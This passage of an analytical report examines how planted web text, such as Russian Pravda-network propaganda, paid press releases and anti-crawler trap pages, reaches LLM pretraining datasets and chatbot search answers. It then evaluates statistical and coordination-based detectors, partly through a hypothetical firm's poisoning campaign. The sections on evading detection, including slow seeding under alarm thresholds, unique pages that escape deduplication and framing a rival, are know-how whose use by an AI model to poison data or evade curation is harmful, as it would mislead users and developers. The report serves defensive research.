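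The count doesn't justify DFRLab's confidence that this concentration "will almost certainly skew" future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. A few dozen articles could be most of the available text on a story that nobody else covers, but on well-covered subjects there would be a great deal of other reporting too.

To find out whether propaganda had reached a finished model, the researchers tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model without post-training. They gave it the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it wrote out the rest. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda network's articles existed, so they used older material from other operations.

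| Material | In Common Crawl | Result with Llama 3.1 405B Base |
|---|---|---|
| Article by the Russian broadcaster RT on alleged US-Ukrainian biological weapons laboratories | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Press release by the Chinese broadcaster CGTN about an Iraq War documentary | Archived as readable text | Almost word for word |
| Contact details in paid press releases from firms linked to Glassbridge, a Chinese influence network | Archived as readable text | Correct phone numbers and addresses |
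| "Reliable Russian News", part of Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | Not reproduced |
| Glassbridge's own news sites | Pages without article text | Not reproduced |

The Glassbridge sites load their articles with browser code, which Common Crawl doesn't run, so it saved empty pages.

One RT article with 17 captures left a clear trace, while the Doppelgänger site, with almost 10,000 archived pages, left none that the test could detect. This fits the evidence that models memorise text that is repeated in their training data. If Meta removed duplicates only within each snapshot, several copies of the RT article could have remained. Other sites may also have reprinted it, so the number of copies is unknown. Meta may have blocked or filtered out the Doppelgänger site, or each of its articles may have appeared only once or twice in training.

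A model's failure to reproduce text is weak evidence that the text was absent from training, because a model can retain traces of strings it cannot complete, as in the Mosaic Memory experiments. Successful reproduction is better evidence that the text was present, especially for phone numbers, which a model is very unlikely to guess, but it shows only memorisation. The researchers did not test whether Llama would also treat the text as true, for example by answering an ordinary question as if the laboratories existed.

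DFRLab acknowledges several of these limits. A page in Common Crawl is not necessarily in anyone's training data. The Llama model is about two generations behind current ones, because few developers release base models of that size. Nobody can reconstruct a training set exactly from a model's completions.

The press releases may be the most relevant result for the grinder firm. Some of this paid promotional text passed a large company's private curation, and the model retained it in enough detail to output a phone number. A single test doesn't show how often this happens.

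### Poisoning or a lack of other sources

Some researchers doubt that the Pravda network has influenced chatbots much. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) presents the best case for this view. "LLM grooming" is a common name for flooding the web with text to influence language models. A data void is a subject on which reliable sources have written little, so a search turns up whatever else exists.

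Alyukov and colleagues were responding to NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, which reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. They object that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts, chose obscure questions meant to get past safety filters, and counted some answers that had flagged the claims as disinformation.

In their own test, they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They ran each prompt four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. The chatbots cited a Pravda site in 34 answers (8%). Only four of those used the link to support the claim, though about a third of the rest treated the site as one side of "conflicting reports".

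The 34 citations came from narrow prompts. NewsGuard's questions produced 14, and the other 20 came from questions that closely followed stories found only on Pravda sites. The researchers argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of prompts, and conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because they found little else.

This is good evidence that the network had not changed answers on widely reported subjects. It is weaker evidence against poisoning in general, because poison should also work best where there is little opposing text, so poisoning and data voids would produce the same pattern on narrow questions. A poisoner can also target a void. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes grooming as an attempt to exploit subjects with few legitimate search results, and an article in Lawfare describes how repetition on fringe sites can fill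 such a gap until AI systems pick up the story. Alyukov and colleagues themselves accept that somebody may create a void on purpose.

The study also can't separate the effects of training from those of web search. According to its methods appendix, all four chatbots had built-in web search and determined when to use it, so a chatbot that cited a Pravda page had most likely just found it online. Testing the effect of training would require asking the same questions with search switched off and comparing the answers with those of a model trained before the network began publishing.

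### Crawler traps in Common Crawl and FineWeb

The most complete record of how published pages reach a released dataset involves tools that opponents of AI training use against crawlers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected 173 candidate addresses from Reddit, mostly from discussions of these tools, and narrowed them to eight public sites that people had said were serving generated text. They looked up each site in the six Common Crawl releases from January to June 2026 and downloaded every archived page to check its contents.

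Five of the eight sites had contributed no generated text. One blocked AI crawlers, for example, and another loaded its text in the browser, so Common Crawl saved the page without it, as with Glassbridge. The three sites that had contributed generated text accounted for 704 captures.

| Site | Captures | Distinct documents | Distinct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 | 97% |
| Trap built by a blogger | 179 | 55 | 31% |
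| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 | 100% |
| Total | 704 | 564 | 80% |

The blogger's trap serves a small pool of pages under many addresses, and one page appeared under 13 of them. Deduplication would therefore remove more than two thirds of the trap's captures before any filtering. Poison Fountain generates a new page for every request, so all 14 of its captures were different and deduplication would remove little.

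Writing a new page each time has a disadvantage for the poisoner, however. Among 2,000 responses that the researchers collected from Poison Fountain, every error they had confirmed by hand occurred only once. A model trained on this text would be exposed to many falsehoods, but to hardly any of them twice. The grinder firm needs one claim repeated in thousands of different wordings, and none of the three sites produced text like that.

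The figure of 14 is also a minimum, because Poison Fountain text that other websites pass on would appear in the archive under those websites' domains. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues looked for phrases that would identify this text but found none, because the distinctive parts never repeat and the repeated parts also occur in ordinary text and code. All three sites in the table belong to the tools' developers, so the study provides little evidence about how much other users contribute.

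The researchers then looked for the same material in FineWeb, which its developers have extended to cover crawls up to June 2025. Only the Nepenthes maze had pages in Common Crawl early enough to be included. They searched the more than 443 million FineWeb documents from two 2025 crawls for 36 maze pages that those crawls had captured, and found one. Its time stamp matched the Common Crawl capture to the second, and FineWeb's language filter had rated its nonsense text as English with a confidence of 0.985.

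Finding one page matches the prediction from the filter tests. When the researchers ran archived maze pages through their reproduction of FineWeb's pipeline, 3.0% survived, which predicts 1.08 survivors among the 36 known pages. The match is a useful but weak check on the reproduction. At that survival rate, there was a 37% chance of finding exactly one page and a 33% chance of finding none. A true rate as low as 0.1% or as high as 14% would also fit the result. Searching for a larger set of known pages would test the predicted rates much better.

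One page of nonsense among hundreds of millions of documents is harmless, but it shows that text from a tool designed to frustrate AI crawlers can get through every processing step and into a dataset that developers use.

### Promotion through live search

In most known cases where planted text changed a chatbot's answers, the text reached the chatbot through live search, not training. Firms in China sell this as a service, publishing promotional articles, invented reviews and fake rankings for chatbots to find. Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) describes a test in which such a system promoted a nonexistent smart bracelet, and some chatbots then recommended it.

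Sellers check their work by asking a chatbot about the client's brand before and after the articles appear. Results this fast almost certainly come from search, because a page can affect pretraining only after it has been crawled and curated and a new model has been released. Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology told Beijing Youth Daily that in most cases the material a model draws on while answering steers it without creating anything like a lasting belief. Another interviewee, Wang Sheng of the news site People's Daily Online, said a system may collect low-quality promotion and still treat it as noise.

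The two routes call for different defences. A developer can quickly block a site from search results, but cannot easily remove what a model has already learned from it. The routes are also connected, because articles written for search stay online. If the grinder firm buys a hundred articles this year to influence search, a crawler may collect them next year for pretraining, at no further cost to the firm.

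### What audits miss

These auditors searched only public datasets. The companies behind the most widely used models do not release their training data, so evidence about it is indirect. Zhang, Tang and colleagues cite reports that many of the longest Chinese tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary were phrases from spam, pornography, gambling or scams. A phrase gets its own token only if it is frequent in the text used to build the tokenizer, so the text OpenAI used for this must have contained a lot of such material. OpenAI may have filtered it out before training the model itself. In January 2026, users also reported that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had inserted Chinese gambling phrases into its output, but nobody outside the company can trace them to a source.

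Datasets are so large that even public ones are hard to audit in full. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) cites an earlier study of Common Crawl that examined only 1% of the files, about 81 gigabytes, because of hardware limits. That sample is large enough to estimate how common adult content is. But if the crawl had collected all 5,000 of the grinder firm's pages, the sample would probably contain about 50 of them, and nobody would have a reason to connect them.

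Finding planted pages would not show how they affect a model either. No auditor has taken a planted claim found in a real corpus and measured how a model's answers differ with and without it in the training data. That would require training the model twice, which is affordable for small models but not for the ones people use.

The known cases are also a biased sample. DFRLab knew which sites to look up because other investigators had already exposed them, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues relied on people who had announced their tools on Reddit. An audit that starts from a list of suspects tends to find campaigns that were careless or wanted attention. As Lian told Beijing Youth Daily, each article in a campaign can look like ordinary promotion, and the common purpose is visible only when someone reads the articles together.

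## Detecting a sudden coordinated rise in text about one entity

Five thousand new pages about one coffee grinder are unusual even if each would pass a quality filter. In principle, a developer could look for such a rise before training, in five steps:

1. Link each mention of a name to an entity, such as a person, firm or product.
2. Estimate how many pages normally mention that entity in one crawl snapshot.
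3. Score how far the latest count departs from the estimate.
4. Test whether the publishers of the new pages are acting together.
5. Choose a response: cap the number of pages, give them less weight, hold them for review or exclude them.

Facebook has used related methods to find groups of fake and hijacked accounts, with very few errors. But it had a record of every account's actions, and a web crawl contains nothing so detailed. Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure on pretraining data.

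### Counting mentions and scoring a rise

Linking mentions to entities takes more than a text search. "Mercury" can be a planet, a metal or a car brand, and reviewers may refer to the grinder by its maker, its model number or both. Software that resolves such names makes mistakes, and running it on billions of pages takes a lot of computation. Counting mentions in a small sample would take less, but it would make campaigns harder to notice.

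The normal rate has to allow for the size of the snapshot. Suppose that the grinder usually appears on 10 pages per billion. In a snapshot of 2 billion pages, the expected count λ is then 20. If pages mention the grinder independently of one another, the count follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing k or more pages is

P = 1 − (sum of e^(−λ) × λ^i / i! for i from 0 to k − 1)

A simple surprise score is −log10(P), which rises by 1 each time the count becomes ten times less likely.

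| Expected pages | Observed pages | Chance of at least that many | Surprise score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 14% | 0.8 |
| 20 | 40 | 1 in 19,000 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 60 | 4 in 10 trillion | 12.4 |
| 200,000 | 202,000 | 1 in 250,000 | 5.4 |

A page count can easily double from 2 to 4 by chance, but it rarely doubles from 20 to 40. Even so, a developer who tracks 10 million entities, each with an expected count of 20, would see about 500 of them double by chance. Flagging only entities that score 6 or higher, which here means 46 pages or more, would cut these false alarms to about five.

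In the last row of the table, a 1% rise in text about a famous person scores higher than a doubling of text about the grinder, because the formula wrongly assumes that pages appear independently. One news report can prompt thousands of others. To correct for this, a developer would have to measure how much each entity's count varied in past snapshots and use a distribution with a wider spread.

Counts can also rise because the crawler changes its behaviour. The Pravda network's surge in Common Crawl was visible in public records, but DFRLab thinks the crawler sped up its archiving of the English-language site in November 2024 because it had come to treat the domain as more valuable. If so, the increase reflects a change in crawling as well as the publisher's output. The increase was also for one domain and spread over many stories, so counts per entity might have shown much less of it.

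### Bursts that last for several snapshots

If a developer scores each snapshot separately, a long campaign can look like several short ones when a snapshot contains fewer of its pages. *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams* (Kleinberg, 2002) describes a model that avoids this. One version handles documents that arrive in batches, such as the papers at a yearly conference, and would also suit crawl snapshots.

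The model assumes that an entity is always in one of two states. In the normal state, it appears in a fraction p0 of documents, which is its average over the whole record. In the burst state, the fraction is p1 = s × p0, where s is a number above 1 that the user chooses. If r of the d documents in a snapshot mention the entity, the cost of assigning state i to that snapshot is

σ(i) = −ln [C(d, r) × p_i^r × (1 − p_i)^(d − r)]

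C(d, r) is the number of ways to choose r documents from d. The cost is low when the state predicts the count well. Entering the burst state adds γ × ln n to the cost, where n is the number of snapshots and γ is usually 1, and leaving it adds nothing. The algorithm finds the sequence of states with the lowest total cost.

Suppose that the grinder appears on 20 pages in each of nine equal snapshots, and then on 60, 40 and 60. The average is 28.3, so with s = 2 the burst state predicts 56.7. The penalty for poor fit is 13.3 lower in the burst state than in the normal state for each count of 60, and 0.6 higher for the count of 40. Leaving the burst for that one snapshot would reduce the fit penalty by 0.6 but add a penalty of ln 12, or 2.5, for re-entering. The algorithm therefore finds one burst of three snapshots. Its weight, the total improvement in fit, is 25.9.

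To check that the bursts were not due to chance, Kleinberg shuffled the messages in an email archive 100 times while keeping the arrival times fixed. The total weight of bursts was about 370,000 in the real archive, compared with an average of 25,000 in the shuffled versions. A developer could set a threshold for flagging bursts in a similar way.

A real burst can still have an uninteresting cause. Many bursts in US presidents' State of the Union addresses up to the 1970s matched national events, but later ones often reflected a change in style, such as the use of contractions. The words "data" and "base" surged in the titles of database papers partly because researchers were writing "database" as two words. A firm that changes the spelling of its brand could cause a similar false alarm.

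Kleinberg also applied the method to the web browsing of about 80 students and counted how many different students contributed to each burst. The count helped separate the interests of a whole class from the habits of one person. A developer could similarly count the domains that contribute to a burst, although one firm can own many domains.

### Signs that the sources are acting together

*Social Fingerprinting* (2017) reports that newer automated Twitter accounts looked genuine individually and stood out only as a group. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes a general way to find such groups by linking accounts that share behavioural traces and then looking for groups in the resulting network. The same approach could link domains in a web crawl.

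| Signal | How a campaign produces it | How honest publishers produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared templates or passages | One writer or program fills in the same outline | Shops copy a maker's specifications, and newspapers reprint agency reports |
| Young or linked domains | The campaign sets up new sites and hosts them together | New businesses use the same hosting company |
| Synchronised publication | All the pages follow one schedule | Writers react to the same event |
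| Uniform sentiment | Every page serves the same client | The product really is good, or really is bad |
| Identical new claims | The writers work from one brief | Journalists report the same discovery |

None of these signals is enough alone, though an extreme case can be persuasive. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) describes thousands of host names made of camera-shopping phrases, all leading to the same IP address. Identical new claims may be the most useful signal against the grinder firm. If 300 sites begin to state in the same month that its burrs last 20 years, and none of them cites a test, independent discovery is unlikely. Finding such claims would take a language model or similar software, which needs much more computation than comparing wording.

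Synchronised publication is harder to detect in a crawl than on a social network. A crawl records when the crawler fetched a page, which may be months after publication, and the date printed on the page may be false.

Near-duplicate removal already produces some evidence of shared templates. A developer who saved the size, domains and capture dates of each duplicate cluster could see that 300 sites had started using one template in the same month. FineWeb2's developers already record cluster size for their repetition weights, but size alone would not be enough, since a cluster of 5,000 documents may be one page that the crawler fetched repeatedly for years.

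Matches between pages can help detect coordination even when few pages merge. With FineWeb's settings, two pages with a similarity of 0.3 have about a 0.09% chance of matching. A set of 5,000 such pages contains 12.5 million pairs, so about 11,500 pairs should match. If the pages came from independent writers and had a similarity of 0.05, the expected number of matches would be below 0.01. A developer could therefore look for entities whose pages match across domains unusually often. Honest pages that quote the same list of specifications would also match, and the test would miss a campaign in which a language model wrote every page separately with little shared wording.

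### What earlier detection systems achieved

Search engines have dealt with planted pages for decades. TrustRank, the method of Gyöngyi and colleagues, relies on the observation that good sites seldom link to spam. The researchers chose 178 reputable sites by hand and used links to spread trust from them through an index of 31 million sites. They computed the scores by repeating

t = 0.85 × T × t + 0.15 × d

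Here t is the list of trust scores, T divides each site's score equally among the sites it links to, and d gives the initial trust to the 178 chosen sites. Sites many links away from those 178 end up with little trust.

They sorted the sites into 20 buckets by score and tested the ranking on 748 sites that one of them had checked by hand. The top five buckets contained virtually no spam, whereas almost 20% of the sites in the second-highest bucket of an ordinary PageRank ordering were spam.

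TrustRank was much weaker lower in its ranking. Keeping only the top ten buckets would have retained 55% of the good sites in the test, and 14% of the retained sites would still have been spam, compared with 18% of the whole test set. More than 13 million sites had no incoming links, so TrustRank could not separate the good sites among them from the bad. A developer can compute similar scores from the links in a crawl, but an honest new coffee company would score much like the grinder firm's newest website.

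*CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) looks for groups of Facebook users who like the same Pages at about the same time. Spammers inflate a Page's "Likes" with fake or hijacked accounts, which are hard to obtain, so they use the same accounts to promote many Pages. CopyCatch searches for at least n users who liked the same m Pages, with all the Likes for any one Page falling within a short period. The version for real data allows some Likes to be missing. The researchers investigated 22 randomly chosen groups and found that all of them had produced Likes by deceit. In tests on synthetic data, however, CopyCatch often missed attacks that only just met the minimum size.

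In a crawl, domains could replace users and entities could replace Pages. The search might look for 20 domains that all started publishing text about the same five products at the same times. This could expose an agency that promotes many clients on the same sites, as sellers of chatbot promotion may do, but not the grinder firm, which promotes one product. Filling the sites with ordinary articles would not hide the pattern. *Spotting Suspicious Link Behavior with fBox* (2014) notes that methods like CopyCatch ignore such camouflage. It adds that the minimum sizes are hard to choose and that catching attacks below them requires a different method.

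In *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) extended the idea to other actions, including log-ins and photo uploads. Their system, SynchroTrap, matches two actions if they involve the same object, such as an IP address or a followed account, and occur within a set time of each other, for example an hour. It then groups accounts with a large share of matching actions. In August 2013, it found 1,156 campaigns involving more than 2 million accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook's security staff inspected random samples and confirmed that, for every type of action, at least 99% of the sampled accounts were malicious.

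Facebook's existing systems for detecting abrupt changes in activity had missed about 87% of the accounts that SynchroTrap found, for the three types of action where a comparison was possible. This suggests that testing for coordination could add a lot to a simple count of mentions. To keep precision high, however, SynchroTrap discarded groups below a minimum size, which the security staff set at 200 accounts, and nobody knows how many campaigns it missed.

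Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2018), in *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, used a classifier to identify bots in a sample of Twitter accounts that had shared articles from unreliable sources. The classifier labelled only 6% of the accounts as bots, but that 6% posted 31% of the sample's tweets linking to such articles. The bots were most active in the first few seconds after an article appeared on Twitter. A small group can therefore produce much of the text on a subject, which is a reason to count publishers as well as pages. The bots' effect on other people varies, and *Measuring user engagement with low credibility media sources* cites cases in which bots were clearly present but had little apparent impact.

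All these systems used information that a crawl either lacks or has only in a weaker form.

| Work | Information it used | Closest equivalent in a crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Gyöngyi and colleagues | Links between sites and 178 sites checked by hand | Links, but the developer must choose and check the trusted sites |
| Beutel and colleagues | User identities and the time of each Like | Domain names and capture dates |
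| Cao and colleagues | Logs of each account's actions, with times, targets and IP addresses | Domain names and capture dates, with no log of who posted what |
| Shao and colleagues | Account data and the time of each tweet | Page text, often without an identifiable author |

### Search engines' current rules

Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) announced three new spam policies. The first, on scaled content abuse, covers large numbers of pages made mainly to manipulate search rankings. The second covers expired domains bought and reused for the same purpose, such as a casino site on a domain that once belonged to a school (Practical Ecommerce, *On-page SEO*). The third, on site reputation abuse, covers low-quality material placed on a trusted site.

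PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reports that Google clarified in May 2026 that its spam policies also apply to AI-generated answers in its search engine. One policy covers "inauthentic mentions", which sounds close to what the grinder firm is doing. But the policies govern search results, not pretraining data.

The rules define what a large search company regards as abuse but include no data on how often it detects abuse. They also depend on the publisher's purpose. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Report Spam Tool Adds Site Reputation & Expired Domains Abuse* (2024), reusing an expired domain counts as abuse if the primary aim is to manipulate rankings with pages of little or no value to users. Google enforces its policies with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers, and may lower a site's ranking. Google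 can restore a ranking after a reviewer's mistake, but a developer can't easily correct a mistake after pretraining.

### Why most alarms could be false

Legitimate surges are common because product launches, elections and deaths all cause many people to write about one entity at once. Even a good detector may therefore produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose that 100,000 entities surge for honest reasons in a given period and 100 surge because of campaigns. A detector that catches 90% of the campaigns and wrongly flags 1% of the honest surges gives this result:

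| Cause of surge | Entities | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Honest | 100,000 | 1,000 | 99,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,090 alarms, or 8%, are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the developer would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.09% without missing more campaigns.

SynchroTrap shows that much lower false-positive rates are possible with good data. If about 1% of the 2 million accounts it flagged were innocent, it would have wrongly flagged 20,000 of Facebook's more than 600 million daily users at the time, or about 0.003%. The comparison is loose because SynchroTrap flagged accounts rather than surges in text, but it gives an idea of how precise a detector of rare events must be.

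Applying a second test, for coordination, to the 1,090 flagged entities could reduce false alarms. If it kept 80% of the campaigns and 2% of the honest surges, 72 campaigns and 20 honest surges would remain. Then 78% of the alarms would be correct, but the two tests together would miss 28 campaigns, compared with 10 for the first test alone. The 2% is probably optimistic, because a film studio's launch shares several signals with a campaign, including press releases, a fixed date and enthusiastic descriptions.

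The harm from a false alarm depends on what the developer does next. If a reviewer spent half an hour on each of the 1,090 entities, the review would take 545 hours, or about 14 weeks for one person. A large company could do that for each major training run. Automatically excluding the text would be much worse, because it would remove pages on 1,000 real events from the training data in order to remove 90 campaigns.

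### Slow campaigns, new names and false accusations

The most obvious way to evade a detector that looks for sudden rises is to add poisoned pages slowly, but the detector still restricts how many can be added. If 20 pages are expected in a snapshot and the alarm is set at 46, adding more than about 25 will probably set it off. Over 12 snapshots, that would limit the grinder firm to about 300 crawled pages instead of 5,000, before deduplication and filtering.

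Beutel and colleagues describe a similar effect as multi-user rate limiting. In their example, no group of 20 users is allowed to like the same five Pages within a week. A spammer with 1,000 accounts who has already promoted a few Pages as fast as possible could then add only about three Likes a day to each further Page. Cao and colleagues also prove an upper limit on coordinated activity, but it offers little reassurance because, for a week divided into hours, their formula allows about 10^49 accounts to act on one object.

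Counting pages over longer periods makes slow campaigns easier to detect. If the expected count is 20 pages per snapshot, 540 pages over 12 snapshots would stand out against an expected 240. This comparison works only if the developer estimated the normal rate before the campaign began. Kleinberg's p0 is an average over the whole record, so a campaign that runs throughout it becomes part of the normal rate.

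A new product has no past rate, so its first 50 pages will look like a surge whoever wrote them. The developer could compare its launch with earlier launches of similar products. This would catch a campaign of 5,000 pages for a grinder if other new grinders had received about 50. It would work less well for an unusual product or a person who suddenly became famous. Poisoning is also likely to work best on small entities, because little other text contradicts it.

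Somebody could also use the detector against an honest firm. A rival could publish thousands of crude pages praising the firm's grinder, in the hope that developers would remove text about it, and genuine reviews might be lost as well. The best protection is to act on the suspicious pages rather than on the entity. Cao and colleagues did something similar for hijacked accounts. They cancelled an account's action only if it matched at least one action by every other account in the group, which spared many actions by the account's real owner. A developer could likewise remove pages that share a template or an unsupported claim and leave other pages about the grinder alone.

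Counting mentions of entities misses backdoors whose poisoned documents don't name a person, firm or product. To detect these, the developer would have to search for bursts of rare phrases, which are far more numerous than entities.

### Caps and other responses

A cap limits all sources or entities in the same way, so nobody has to judge anyone's intentions. But different caps have very different effects. In the earlier example with invented survival rates, 300 of the firm's pages and 36 independent pages about its grinder remained after filtering. Suppose the firm's pages are on 10 domains and the independent pages on 36.

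| Rule | Firm's pages left | Independent pages left |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 300 | 36 |
| At most 20 pages per domain | 200 | 36 |
| At most 100 pages per entity, chosen at random | about 89 | about 11 |
| At most 3 pages per domain about any one entity | 30 | 36 |

The cap per entity reduces the firm's count by 70% but leaves its lead at about 8 to 1. It could stop an attack that depends on the number of poisoned documents but would do little to balance the text on a disputed opinion. Giving every page about the grinder less weight has the same limitation. The cap per domain and entity works much better here because the firm wrote many pages on each site and its critics did not.

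The firm could respond by paying for more domains. Losing good text is the greater problem. A limit of 20 pages per domain would remove nearly all of Wikipedia. A limit of three pages per domain about one entity would reduce 200 forum threads by different owners of the grinder to three, and a newspaper's coverage of an election to three articles. The developer could exempt trusted sites, but would then have to judge which sites to trust, and those sites would become more attractive to poisoners.

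When the evidence is unclear, holding suspicious text for a later training run seems the most sensible response. Independent writers usually keep discussing a real event, so the developer can check whether they confirm the early claims. In the meantime, the model would know less about recent events. Excluding pages makes sense only when there is strong evidence that they belong to a campaign.

### Proposed checks that nobody has tested

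Graf and colleagues propose three changes to curation but did not test any of them.

- **Separating comments from articles:** Text extraction could remove comments entirely or apply different filters to them, such as filters based on quality or age. Removal would stop poisoned comments wherever the software recognised them, but the model would also lose honest comments from people who own the product.
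- **Filtering by provenance:** The developer could flag pages that let anyone post without an account, or give them less weight. This would also penalise good articles whose publishers have open comment sections.
- **Comparing snapshots of a page:** The developer could treat a page as riskier if new user-written text appears between two crawls. Every active discussion would meet that condition, so the check would probably need a second signal, such as the same new claim on many unrelated pages.

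These checks would find text that a poisoner adds to other people's pages, but the grinder firm's own websites would pass all three. Only a comparison across domains could show that those sites belong to one campaign, and none of the proposals includes a count of mentions per entity.

Public pipelines don't ordinarily include such a count either. It is missing from the typical curation steps that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues list. The list doesn't rule out exceptions, especially among companies that keep their methods secret, so it is unclear whether any developer monitors the volume of text about individual entities.
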